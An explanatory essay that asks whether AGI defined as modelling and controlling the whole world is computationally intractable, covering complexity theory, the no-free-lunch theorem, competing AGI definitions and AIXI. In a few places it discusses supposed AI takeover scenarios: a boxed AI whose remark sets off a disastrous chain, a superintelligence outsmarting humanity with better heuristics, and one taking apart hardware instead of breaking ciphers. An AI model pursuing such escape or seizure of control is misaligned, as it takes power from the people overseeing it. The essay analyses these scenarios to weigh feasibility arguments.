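# Whether an AGI able to model and control the whole world is computationally intractable

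## What it would mean to model and control the whole world

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, such as reading a contract or planning a journey. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed both individuals and large groups of experts at nearly all such tasks. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about when either might arrive. Much of the disagreement concerns extreme outcomes, in which an AI system takes control from humanity or brings almost unlimited wealth and knowledge.

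Some sceptics say that AGI cannot exist, and one family of their arguments starts from a much more demanding definition of it. Under this whole-world definition, an AGI must have a model of the entire world that is good enough to predict the results of any action, and must be able to use that model to bring the world into whatever state it chooses. These sceptics conclude that no machine could do the necessary computation, so there will be no AGI and none of the catastrophes or utopias it is supposed to bring.

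The claim about computation is the strongest part of this argument. Even the writers most afraid of AI accept that no machine could predict the future of everything. It is still unclear whether AGI would need to do this, and whether the extreme outcomes require a system that does.

### Who defines AGI this way

Very few people define AGI as a system able to model and control the whole world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI, in the report's sense, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would perhaps work ten times faster. This is a very high standard, but it is still relative to human ability, and the report states that ASI would be "neither omniscient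 nor omnipotent".

The most alarmed writers don't use the whole-world definition either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, define intelligence in its online supplement, under *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, as predicting what will happen and steering towards chosen outcomes. Something can do this well or badly, in a narrow field or a wide one, and they add that no finite mind can do it with perfect efficiency. A hostile review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accuses them of building their conclusion into this definition. Perhaps they do rely on it too heavily, but it doesn't require omniscience.

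More often, writers attribute the whole-world idea to other people and call it a mistake. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes an implicit assumption that a superintelligence's power will be "practically unbounded", and traces it to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and for which nothing would be uncertain. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), from the same organisation, retells a story of this kind. A boxed AI makes a remark that alters the listener's tone of voice with the next person she meets, and a chain of events that no human could follow leads to disaster. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) describes a "common fantasy" that a powerful enough mind could answer any question. None of these passages names a researcher who defines AGI or ASI this way.

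The people who adopt something like the definition mostly use it to argue for impossibility. In *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, a personal newsletter, Laforte argues that superintelligence requires total accuracy and hence infinite knowledge, which would take infinite computing power, and is therefore impossible. He still expects a "supercharged general intelligence" to arrive before long and upend the economy, so his impossibility result gives very little comfort. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith come nearer to being scholarly defenders of a perfect standard, but they argue only that a machine cannot perfectly model the human neurocognitive system, a small piece of the world.

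How such a large meaning could attach itself to a modest term is easier to see from the history. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates two scales that popular usage has fused, how general a system is and how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow; the first large language models were general and barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that many people who now say "AGI" mean ASI. Push both scales to their ends, every subject and perfect performance, and the result is the whole-world definition. (Whether any finite system deserves the word "general" is a separate quarrel, between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis.)

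### Exact, approximate, comparative

"Model and control the whole world" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in what they ask of a machine.

The *exact* version, which asks for correct prediction and full control of everything, fails regardless of computational complexity, because the machine is part of the world and would have to model itself along with the rest. As one commenter on the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* put it, simulating the entire universe would take more resources than the universe contains. Full control also poses a logical difficulty, because two such systems with different aims could not both achieve them, so there could never be more than one.

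The *approximate* version asks for good approximations of everything that matters. Whether this is tractable depends on which things matter and how much error is acceptable. It is reasonable to ask a forecaster whether a colleague will come to work tomorrow, but not what her exact thoughts will be next Thursday, which a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* called "a crazy thing to expect anyway". Control can also replace prediction. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at 20 degrees without predicting who will open the window. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites John von Neumann's remark that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones, and gives the example of warehouse operators who put barcodes on the floor so that their robots need not work out where they are.

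The *comparative* version requires only better prediction and control than any rival has. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe under *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, without playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Stockfish wins by searching better than its opponents, although it has not solved chess. Most takeover scenarios, so far as they involve prediction, rely on this comparative version. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts real limits on what an ASI could foresee but denies that they would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

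### Four obstacles

Arguments for impossibility tend to mix several obstacles that have different causes. A problem may be uncomputable, intractable, unpredictable or unmodellable.

A problem is *uncomputable* if no algorithm can solve every instance of it, even with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a program H could always do this correctly, we could write a second program that runs H on its own text and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about this program, so H cannot exist. The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but a competent programmer can still easily tell whether many particular programs will stop.

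An *intractable* problem is solvable in principle, but the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. One example is finding the shortest round trip for a delivery van that must visit every address on a list. With 20 addresses there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and with 60 there are about 7 × 10^79. Some exact methods are faster than trying every route, but the running times guaranteed for the established ones still grow exponentially with the number of addresses.

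Weather is unpredictable in the sense that forecasts depend on details too fine to measure. Heninger and Johnson estimate that a simulation is useful for about ten days, after which historical averages do better. If an error doubles every day, extending the forecast by ten days requires an initial measurement 1,024 times finer, and extending it by another ten days requires a further factor of 1,024.

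Something is *unmodellable* when nobody has adequate equations for it or the data to fit them. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* gave the example of how people will react to a plan when the planner does not know who will notice it. Landgrebe and Smith make this kind of claim about the human mind. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to their book, objects that they establish impossibility only for current mathematical techniques, and that perfect models may be neither needed nor helpful.

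These obstacles can occur separately. Chess has complete rules and no measurement error, yet perfect play would take too much computation. Three short equations that a laptop solves in an instant can be chaotic. More computing power helps somewhat with intractable problems, better instruments let us predict chaotic systems a little further ahead, and new theory or data may let us model what we currently can't. The only remedy for an uncomputable problem is to ask a narrower question. An argument like the one in ICBTheory's *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, which presents computability, entropy and complexity as barriers to general intelligence, has to show that each barrier applies to the tasks an AGI would face. *10 quick takes about AGI* says its author has never seen anyone make that link convincingly. Genewein and colleagues list limits from physics, measurement, complexity and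 logic in separate rows, but concede that the list does not make it easy to tell whether an ASI could, say, "cure" ageing.

### What "NP-hard" does and does not rule out

Of the four, intractability has the most developed theory and causes the most confusion. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the resources needed to compute something matter philosophically even after we know it is computable. Complexity theorists measure how these resources grow with the size *n* of a problem. They count polynomial growth, such as *n*², as feasible, but not exponential growth, such as 2^*n*. At *n* = 300, *n*² is 90,000 steps and 2^*n* is about 2 × 10^90.

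The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not any algorithm can find one that fast. For example, 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes/no variables can be assigned values so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition states values for three variables and holds if at least one of them has its stated value. A proposed assignment is easy to check, but finding one may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Both 3-SAT and the delivery round are NP-hard. No one has proved that P and NP differ, but Aaronson (2017) explains in *P =? NP* why it is reasonable to conjecture that they do.

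The conjectures here are open to revision. The exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's proof had passed a mechanical check but no outside review. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising a review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. Williams told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Even if the proof holds, P versus NP remains open, because the new algorithm runs in subexponential rather than polynomial time. Subexponential growth can be barely slower than exponential or much slower, so knowing that the algorithm is subexponential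 doesn't show how it would perform on problems of practical size.

Two qualifications about NP-hardness matter more for AGI than any of this. First, it concerns the *worst case*, meaning that if P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance. Second, it usually concerns the *exact* answer. Gwern reports that people have found provably shortest tours for as many as 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 a tour of 1,904,711 cities was within 0.0474% of the best possible, a difference that would be negligible to a delivery firm.

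A commenter on the forum copy of *Complexity No Bar to AI* objected that complexity is still a decent guide to what is hard, especially when one asks about the average case of an approximate answer. That seems right, so the sceptic needs to prove that approximate answers are hard to find in the average case, not just that exact answers are hard to find in the worst case. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson calls it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would stop computers from replacing mathematicians. He says it suggests only that the computers, like human mathematicians, would have no general-purpose shortcut.

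### A world of 300 variables

A small invented world shows how modelling a world can differ from controlling it. This world consists of 300 yes/no facts, such as whether a particular door is open or a particular lamp is lit. A state of the world is one complete list of answers, and there are 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms, so a table that used one atom per state would need about 20 billion times that many.

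This world can still be modeled if each variable's next value depends on the present values of just five others, and if the variables change independently of one another given the present state. Five yes/no values combine in 32 ways, so 32 numbers, the chance of a "yes" under each combination, determine how a variable behaves. All 300 variables together need 300 × 32 = 9,600 numbers, which would fit in a small spreadsheet. Simulating one step takes 300 look-ups. An ordinary computer can do 10,000 simulated runs, enough to estimate the chance that a given lamp is lit at step 1,000 to within about half a percentage point. The number of possible states is not an obstacle, because the model never lists them.

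Planning, however, is NP-hard even when the agent knows the rules perfectly, sees everything, meets no chance events and needs only one move. Suppose 60 of the variables are switches that the agent can set as it likes, and the other 240 are lamps. Each lamp is wired to three switches and lights at the next step if at least one of them is in the position that the lamp requires. Finding switch settings that light every lamp is the 3-SAT problem, with the switches as its variables and the lamps as its conditions. A method that quickly found a plan in every world of this type, at every size, would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Longer plans make the worst case harder still, and Gwern's list of hard problems includes planning when the agent sees only part of the state.

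However, the theorem is about how difficulty grows with size, and current solvers could handle this board of 60 switches in moments. Ciphers are worlds of similar size that do defeat planners, because they are designed to be easy to run and hard to control. AES, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, works on a 128-bit block with a 128-bit key, or 256 yes/no values in all. Any phone can run it forward almost instantly, but with the best published attacks, finding the key that turns one given text into another takes a search through close to 2^128 possibilities. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some ciphers will hold against a superintelligence, but questions why this would matter to a machine that could take the computer apart instead.

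In the lamp example, lighting most of the lamps can be easier than lighting all of them. Each lamp stays dark under only one of the eight settings of its three switches, so an agent that sets the switches by tossing coins will light 210 of the 240 on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing noticeably more than that seven-eighths share on every board is NP-hard, even for boards on which a perfect setting exists. Approximation can therefore also be hard in the worst case, and a sceptic could fairly build an argument on that. But to win a contest, an agent only has to light more lamps than its rival. An agent that lights 230 beats one that lights 220, even though neither has solved the board or has any guarantee about the next one. Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, describes a robot takeover in similar terms, saying that the robots would need imperfect heuristics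 that were better than ours.

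## LeCun against Hassabis on whether any finite system is general

If every finite agent relies on imperfect heuristics, which suit some problems better than others, then perhaps no finite agent is general, and AGI is impossible however powerful the computer. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued something close to this for years. In 2019 he said that people think they are general only because they cannot imagine the tasks they cannot do. In 2020 he said that one could speak of rat-level or human-level intelligence, but that general intelligence did not exist. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes both remarks and takes them much further than LeCun does.

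LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about general intelligence in December 2025. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck, LeCun called the concept "complete BS", arguing that the term really means human-level intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as defined by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is roughly performance averaged over every computable environment, with simpler ones counting for more. Hassabis granted that brains are not universal in that sense, but called them "extremely general".

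LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis agreed that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, has a finite memory and limited time to decide. But Hassabis was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

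LeCun and Hassabis agree about more than their tone suggests. LeCun said there were "lots of mathematical arguments" for his view (Fast Company, 2025), and his side relies most on the no-free-lunch theorem. Hassabis also accepts that theorem, and concedes that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved a version of the theorem for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a version for search in 1997. In the learning version, all methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally.

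Suppose a forager sorts mushrooms by cap colour (red or brown), stem height (tall or short) and skin (spotted or plain). That makes eight kinds, each either edible or poisonous, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible worlds. She has tested three red kinds, all poisonous, and three brown kinds, all edible. She guesses that colour determines whether a mushroom is poisonous, so she expects the remaining red kind to be poisonous and the remaining brown kind to be edible. Her brother guesses the opposite for both.

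Four of the 256 worlds agree with her tests, one for each way the two untested kinds could turn out. She is right about both kinds in one world, right about one kind in two worlds, and wrong about both in one world, so she averages one right out of two. Her brother and a friend who tosses a coin also average one out of two. The averages would be the same for any other six results she might have had.

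Now suppose we know that a single feature decides whether a kind is poisonous. Only six of the 256 worlds are like that, since there are three features and either value of each could be the poisonous one. The tests rule out all of these except the world where the red kinds are poisonous, because the poisonous red kinds included both tall and short stems and both spotted and plain skins. The forager is then right about both remaining kinds, and her brother is wrong. Her expectation that one feature decides is an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some explanations of its data to others. No learner does better than chance without a bias that happens to fit the world.

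So the theorem rules out a learner that beats chance on unseen cases in every possible world. Neither more computing power nor a larger stock of methods would change this. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI that can choose among many algorithms escapes the theorem, but the procedure for choosing is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

The theorem gives much weaker grounds for pessimism about this world, because it averages over all possible worlds and nearly all of them are patternless. With 30 yes/no features instead of three, there are about a billion kinds of mushroom, and a world is a list of verdicts, one for each kind. Computer programs under a million bits long could print fewer than one in 2^1,000,000,000 of these lists. A learner that did superbly on all of those, and no better than chance on the rest, would have an average score indistinguishable from that of coin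 flipping.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of reasoning tests, argues in a passage Yampolskiy quotes that "every possible problem" in the theorem means a uniform spread over problems, whereas the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. The physicist Max Tegmark and two colleagues argued in 2017 that neural networks do so well partly because the laws of physics tend to produce simple patterns, with symmetry and mostly local interactions. A single learner that does well on nearly every problem in the physical world could therefore exist, though this doesn't show that anyone can build one.

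### Unlimited time and memory

Hassabis instead bases his use of "general" on the theory of Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A single such machine, given the right program, can carry out any computation that any other can. He wrote that a general system has an architecture "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory", and enough data. He regards the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

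Taken literally, this standard is too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with an unlimited supply of disks could run any program too, and nobody thinks it was an AGI. The hard part is learning, meaning finding the right program from examples. In principle, a simple procedure can do even that by running all programs in order of length, giving each more time on every pass, until one reproduces the data. But if the shortest program that fits is 1,000 bits long, the procedure may have to try more than 10^301 others first. The search is computable but intractable, so a standard that assumes "enough time" leaves out the difficulty.

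*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that LeCun co-wrote, argues that people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. Its authors think this holds even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt. The claim is true, but it is equally true of every finite system. A brain, a data centre and a thermostat all handle a share of the possible functions that rounds to zero, so we can't use that share to judge which of them is more general. By this measure no machine or person would count as general, whereas almost any computer would meet Hassabis's theoretical standard.

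LeCun's better argument is about brains in particular. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. He argues that if a device put them in a random but fixed order before they reached the brain, the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does, even if surgeons fitted the device in infancy. The cortex's wiring is mostly local and depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Nobody has tried this on a person, and LeCun himself calls the argument a quasi-mathematical demonstration, but it is plausible.

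A little information would also be enough to correct the scrambling. Specifying one order of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. An engineer with recordings from the scrambled nerve could probably reconstruct the order, since neighbouring points in a scene tend to be about equally bright, and could then build a second device to undo the scrambling. People could therefore solve a task that no visual cortex can learn. Whether that makes people general depends on whether their instruments, notes and years of spare time count as part of the system. Hassabis's examples, science and the 747, depend on counting them.

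### Are people general?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says that people are not general and that tools don't change this much. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so humans are not general if a machine can learn even one task that no human can. His candidates include reconstructing a face from a voice or from DNA, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. Narrow AI systems had already done all of these when he wrote. To show that a task is beyond any human, he proposes estimating how fast an average person takes in information and checking whether that person could learn the task in a 120-year life.

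The argument is valid, and most people would accept its conclusion about unaided individuals. But the definition is extremely strong. If two agents can each learn something the other cannot, neither is general, and that may be the normal situation when resources are finite. Yampolskiy himself says that his AGI is a superset of all narrow AIs and that "there is no difference" between it and superintelligence. He says this settles the dispute over how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it, because a sudden jump follows "from definitions". This is wrong, because the time a machine takes to get from typical human ability to superhuman ability depends on engineering, and using the name AGI only for the last stage doesn't reduce it.

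Chess raises the same question about tools. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Carlsen is "actually any good at chess" and answer that he isn't, since writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. But people write those programs. An unaided brain loses to a machine at chess and many other tasks. Comparing a civilisation equipped with computers to those same computers is harder, and it is closer to what Hassabis means when he praises the brain.

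### Adaptation in place of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as its goal. They say a useful definition has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that every popular one fails at least one of these tests. They consider Legg and Hutter's measure infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can, which they consider inconsistent because a standard tied to humans isn't general. They anticipate the objection that this is mere semantics, and reply that a badly named goal can lead researchers to copy human abilities and neglect useful ones that people lack.

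Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns a new skill, not by how many skills it has. They think the way to build one is with self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and with world models, which predict the results of actions.

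They also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones, and that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They rely partly on the no-free-lunch theorem and partly on the claim that a system spreading a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks gives almost nothing to each. The energy argument assumes that tasks have nothing in common. A student uses the same reading ability for history and chemistry, and what she learns for one often helps with the other. They accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure and hurts when they compete. How far specialists win therefore depends on how much structure useful tasks share, which no theorem settles.

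They also allow an exception that considerably weakens the claim. A broad system could match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing each question to the part that handles it best. Many large language models already do something similar. From outside, a thousand coordinated specialists under one interface would look like a generalist, and would be as useful or as dangerous as one.

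This paper comes closer than most academic work to calling AGI intractable. "Generality is intractable", Goldfeder and colleagues write, citing results on the worst-case hardness of planning. But "generality" here means competence across arbitrary environments, and they add that planning is still possible in practice, because an agent that restricts the environments and goals it must handle can use their structure to avoid the worst cases. LeCun's denial of general intelligence does not imply that machines will stay below human level. An SAI would have to be able to overtake people at everything they do, which is a more demanding standard than the median human level that Genewein and colleagues require of an AGI.

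The definition of SAI requires the extra tasks to have "utility" but doesn't specify what that is or who decides. The speed of learning also depends on which skills the system has to learn. A test of SAI would therefore need a list or a sample of tasks, just as a test of AGI does, and choosing them would bring back most of the same arguments.

### Generality over a set of tasks, at a price

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes that choice part of the definition. It defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution for how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computation, memory, data, time and tool use. Given these, an AGI must succeed at most tasks drawn from the distribution. It must also adapt within a task, transfer what it learns between tasks, combine skills, withstand small changes, and meet four further requirements,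 such as knowing how likely it is to succeed.

The first theorem is that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. If an agent does well on one task and badly on another, it is an AGI under a distribution that always draws the first task but not under one that always draws the second. Majumdar concludes that "this system is an AGI" is undefined without a task distribution.

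The second theorem shows that an agent can stop counting as an AGI when the mix of tasks it faces changes. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail on 5% of tasks, and an agent's only weakness is a task that currently never comes up. If the world changes so that this task makes up 6% of the total, the agent is no longer an AGI. Majumdar describes such shifts as "arbitrarily small", which overstates the result, because the proof needs a shift larger than the allowed failure rate. After a 1% shift, this agent would fail at most 1% of the time, which is within the 5% limit.

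Majumdar also claims that no algorithm can correctly determine for every agent whether it is an AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem, a result related to the halting problem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But if AGI is defined by a finite list of tasks and a fixed time limit, someone could in principle test an agent by running it on every task, so the difficulty arises only for broader definitions.

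None of this makes AGI impossible. Most useful adjectives are relative (a fast human runner would be slow for a horse), and a company that says its model matches office workers at office tasks has already given most of what Majumdar asks for. The analysis rules out only the absolute reading. An unlimited class of tasks includes the halting problem, so no system can solve them all. Majumdar points out that once the class is restricted enough for a system to succeed, the claim's content comes entirely from the restriction.

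The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the same absolute reading in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He complained that alarmists imagined AGI as all-knowing and all-powerful. He argued that Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect, could foresee everything, but a real knower has to learn about objects and people by dealing with them, one domain at a time. This is right as an objection to the whole-world definition. It applies less to a system that also learns one domain at a time but does so faster than people, or that runs as thousands of copies that share what they learn.

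Pei Wang, an AI researcher, and Bennett (2025) both start from the premise that no agent can compute everything. In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett reports that Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and that Wang's reasoning system, NARS, works on the assumption that its knowledge and resources are always insufficient. On this view, Laplace's demon is a poor model of intelligence because something that already knows everything never has to adapt. Bennett's own standard for AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who has to choose which experiments are worth the time.

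### Four definitions compared

Three of the most frequently used definitions of AGI compare systems with humans. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by breadth and performance. A system at its "Competent" level does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

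| Definition | Range of tasks | Compared with | Full world model needed? | Would a person pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", not specified further | No | No. Nobody outperforms other people at most jobs |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | The median adult who has the skill in question | No | Almost nobody, since each person is skilled in only a few fields |
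| Hendrycks and colleagues | Human cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | No | A well-educated adult would |
| Whole-world definition | Everything | Nobody; the standard is absolute | Yes | No, and neither would any finite system |

A person fails the first two definitions because they require one system to have the skills of many people, such as an accountant, a translator, a programmer and a radiographer. LeCun and Yampolskiy are therefore right that individual humans aren't general by some well-known standards, but this isn't evidence about whether a machine could meet them. Only the definition in the last row requires a model of everything. A proof shows that sufficiently general agents must contain some model of their surroundings, but that model can be partial and approximate.

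The rows also differ in how easy their claims are to disprove. Hendrycks and colleagues name a reference person, so a tester can give that person and the machine the same questions. Checking whether a machine meets the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" would take a survey of the whole economy, and the answer would change as machines took over tasks and people moved to others.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

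OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) cites a report from The New Stack that, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim to have reached AGI.

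Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious. He wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" without defining the term and, as Free Press Journal's *AGI Has Arrived* reports, mentioned that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such an announcement confuses the debate, and that Astra still does not meet the conventional definitions of AGI despite its advances in areas such as programming.

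Part of this dispute is about words. If Huang means that Astra does many kinds of work well, Marcus could agree and still reject the label. But under the charter's definition, the question is factual. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. These scores don't show whether it outperforms the people who do such work, because that would require their scores on the same tasks, but the workflow result suggests that much office work is still beyond it.

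The most disputed score raises both a verbal question and a factual one. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into a game it has never seen, without instructions, and people solve essentially all of the games. Astra scored 99.9% when the software around it let it keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% on the standard set-up, which discards that reasoning after every move. Nobody disputes either figure, but which one measures Astra depends on whether its saved reasoning is part of the system. The cases of the engineer and the scrambled nerve raised the same question about people. I think the higher figure is the fairer comparison with human players, who can remember their last move, although the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies.

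ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world outside them. If this objection is right, Astra's skill will drop when rules change midway or when chance and other people interfere, and experiments can test this.

LeCun and Hassabis's argument over the word "general" tends to hide a factual disagreement. Both think today's models are missing something, but they differ over how much. LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and called those who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". Hassabis, at Davos in January 2026, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that it may take "one or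 two more breakthroughs".

Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, told an interviewer that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs (reported by The Decoder). He has raised his standard for the term, as anyone may, but an employer could measure whether a model improves as much as a new employee does during a month in an unfamiliar job.

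## AIXI, an agent defined to handle every computable world

When Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, he was referring to a theory with exact definitions. The theory centres on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its world and is meant to do as well as possible in any world that a computer program could generate. It is the closest thing in the literature to a formal version of the whole-world definition.

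*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts from the observation that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess and every problem in NP trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has written down exactly what problem a driver is solving. Hutter offers AIXI as a mathematical statement of that problem.

### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can by some final cycle. If it knew the program behind its environment and had unlimited time, it could check every possible course of action and take the best one.

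AIXI isn't given the program, so it treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world. A program *q* of length ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. It is also an inductive bias, like the forager's assumption that a single feature decides which mushrooms are poisonous.

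AIXI then learns by discarding every program whose output disagrees with AIXI's observations. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. For programs that involve no chance, this is the same as applying Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

Finally, AIXI plans with all the remaining programs at once. Suppose it has two buttons and only two programs remain. Under both programs, button A gives a reward of 1 each time. Button B gives no reward under the first program, which is 20 bits long, and a reward of 4 under the second, which is 22 bits long. The first program has 4 times the weight of the second, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If it has one press left, the expected reward is 1 for A and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for B, so it presses A.

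With ten presses left, the best choice changes to B. Pressing A every time earns 10. Pressing B once reveals which program is true. If B gives a reward, which has a 20% chance, AIXI keeps pressing it and earns 40. If it doesn't, AIXI returns to A and earns 9. The average is 8 + 7.2 = 15.2, which is more than 10, so AIXI tries B. AIXI explores whenever the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up, so its designer didn't have to add curiosity separately.

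The whole procedure fits into one equation:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *k* is the current cycle and *m* the last one. In cycle *i*, the action is $a_i$, the observation is $o_i$ and the reward is $r_i$. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program *q* in bits. The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given these actions, would produce exactly these observations and rewards. Past cycles are fixed at what happened, so this sum excludes any program that contradicts them. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. Each $\sum$ further left averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the best action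 in reply. The arg max at the front returns the action that starts the best plan.

AIXI's predictions come from a method that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. A simplified version predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing the symbol favoured by the greater weight of programs that match the data so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 (Solomonoff restricts the programs so that this holds), and the program that generates the sequence, if it is ℓ bits long, always keeps its weight of 2^−ℓ. The method therefore makes at most ℓ mistakes, or 1,000 for a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence is.

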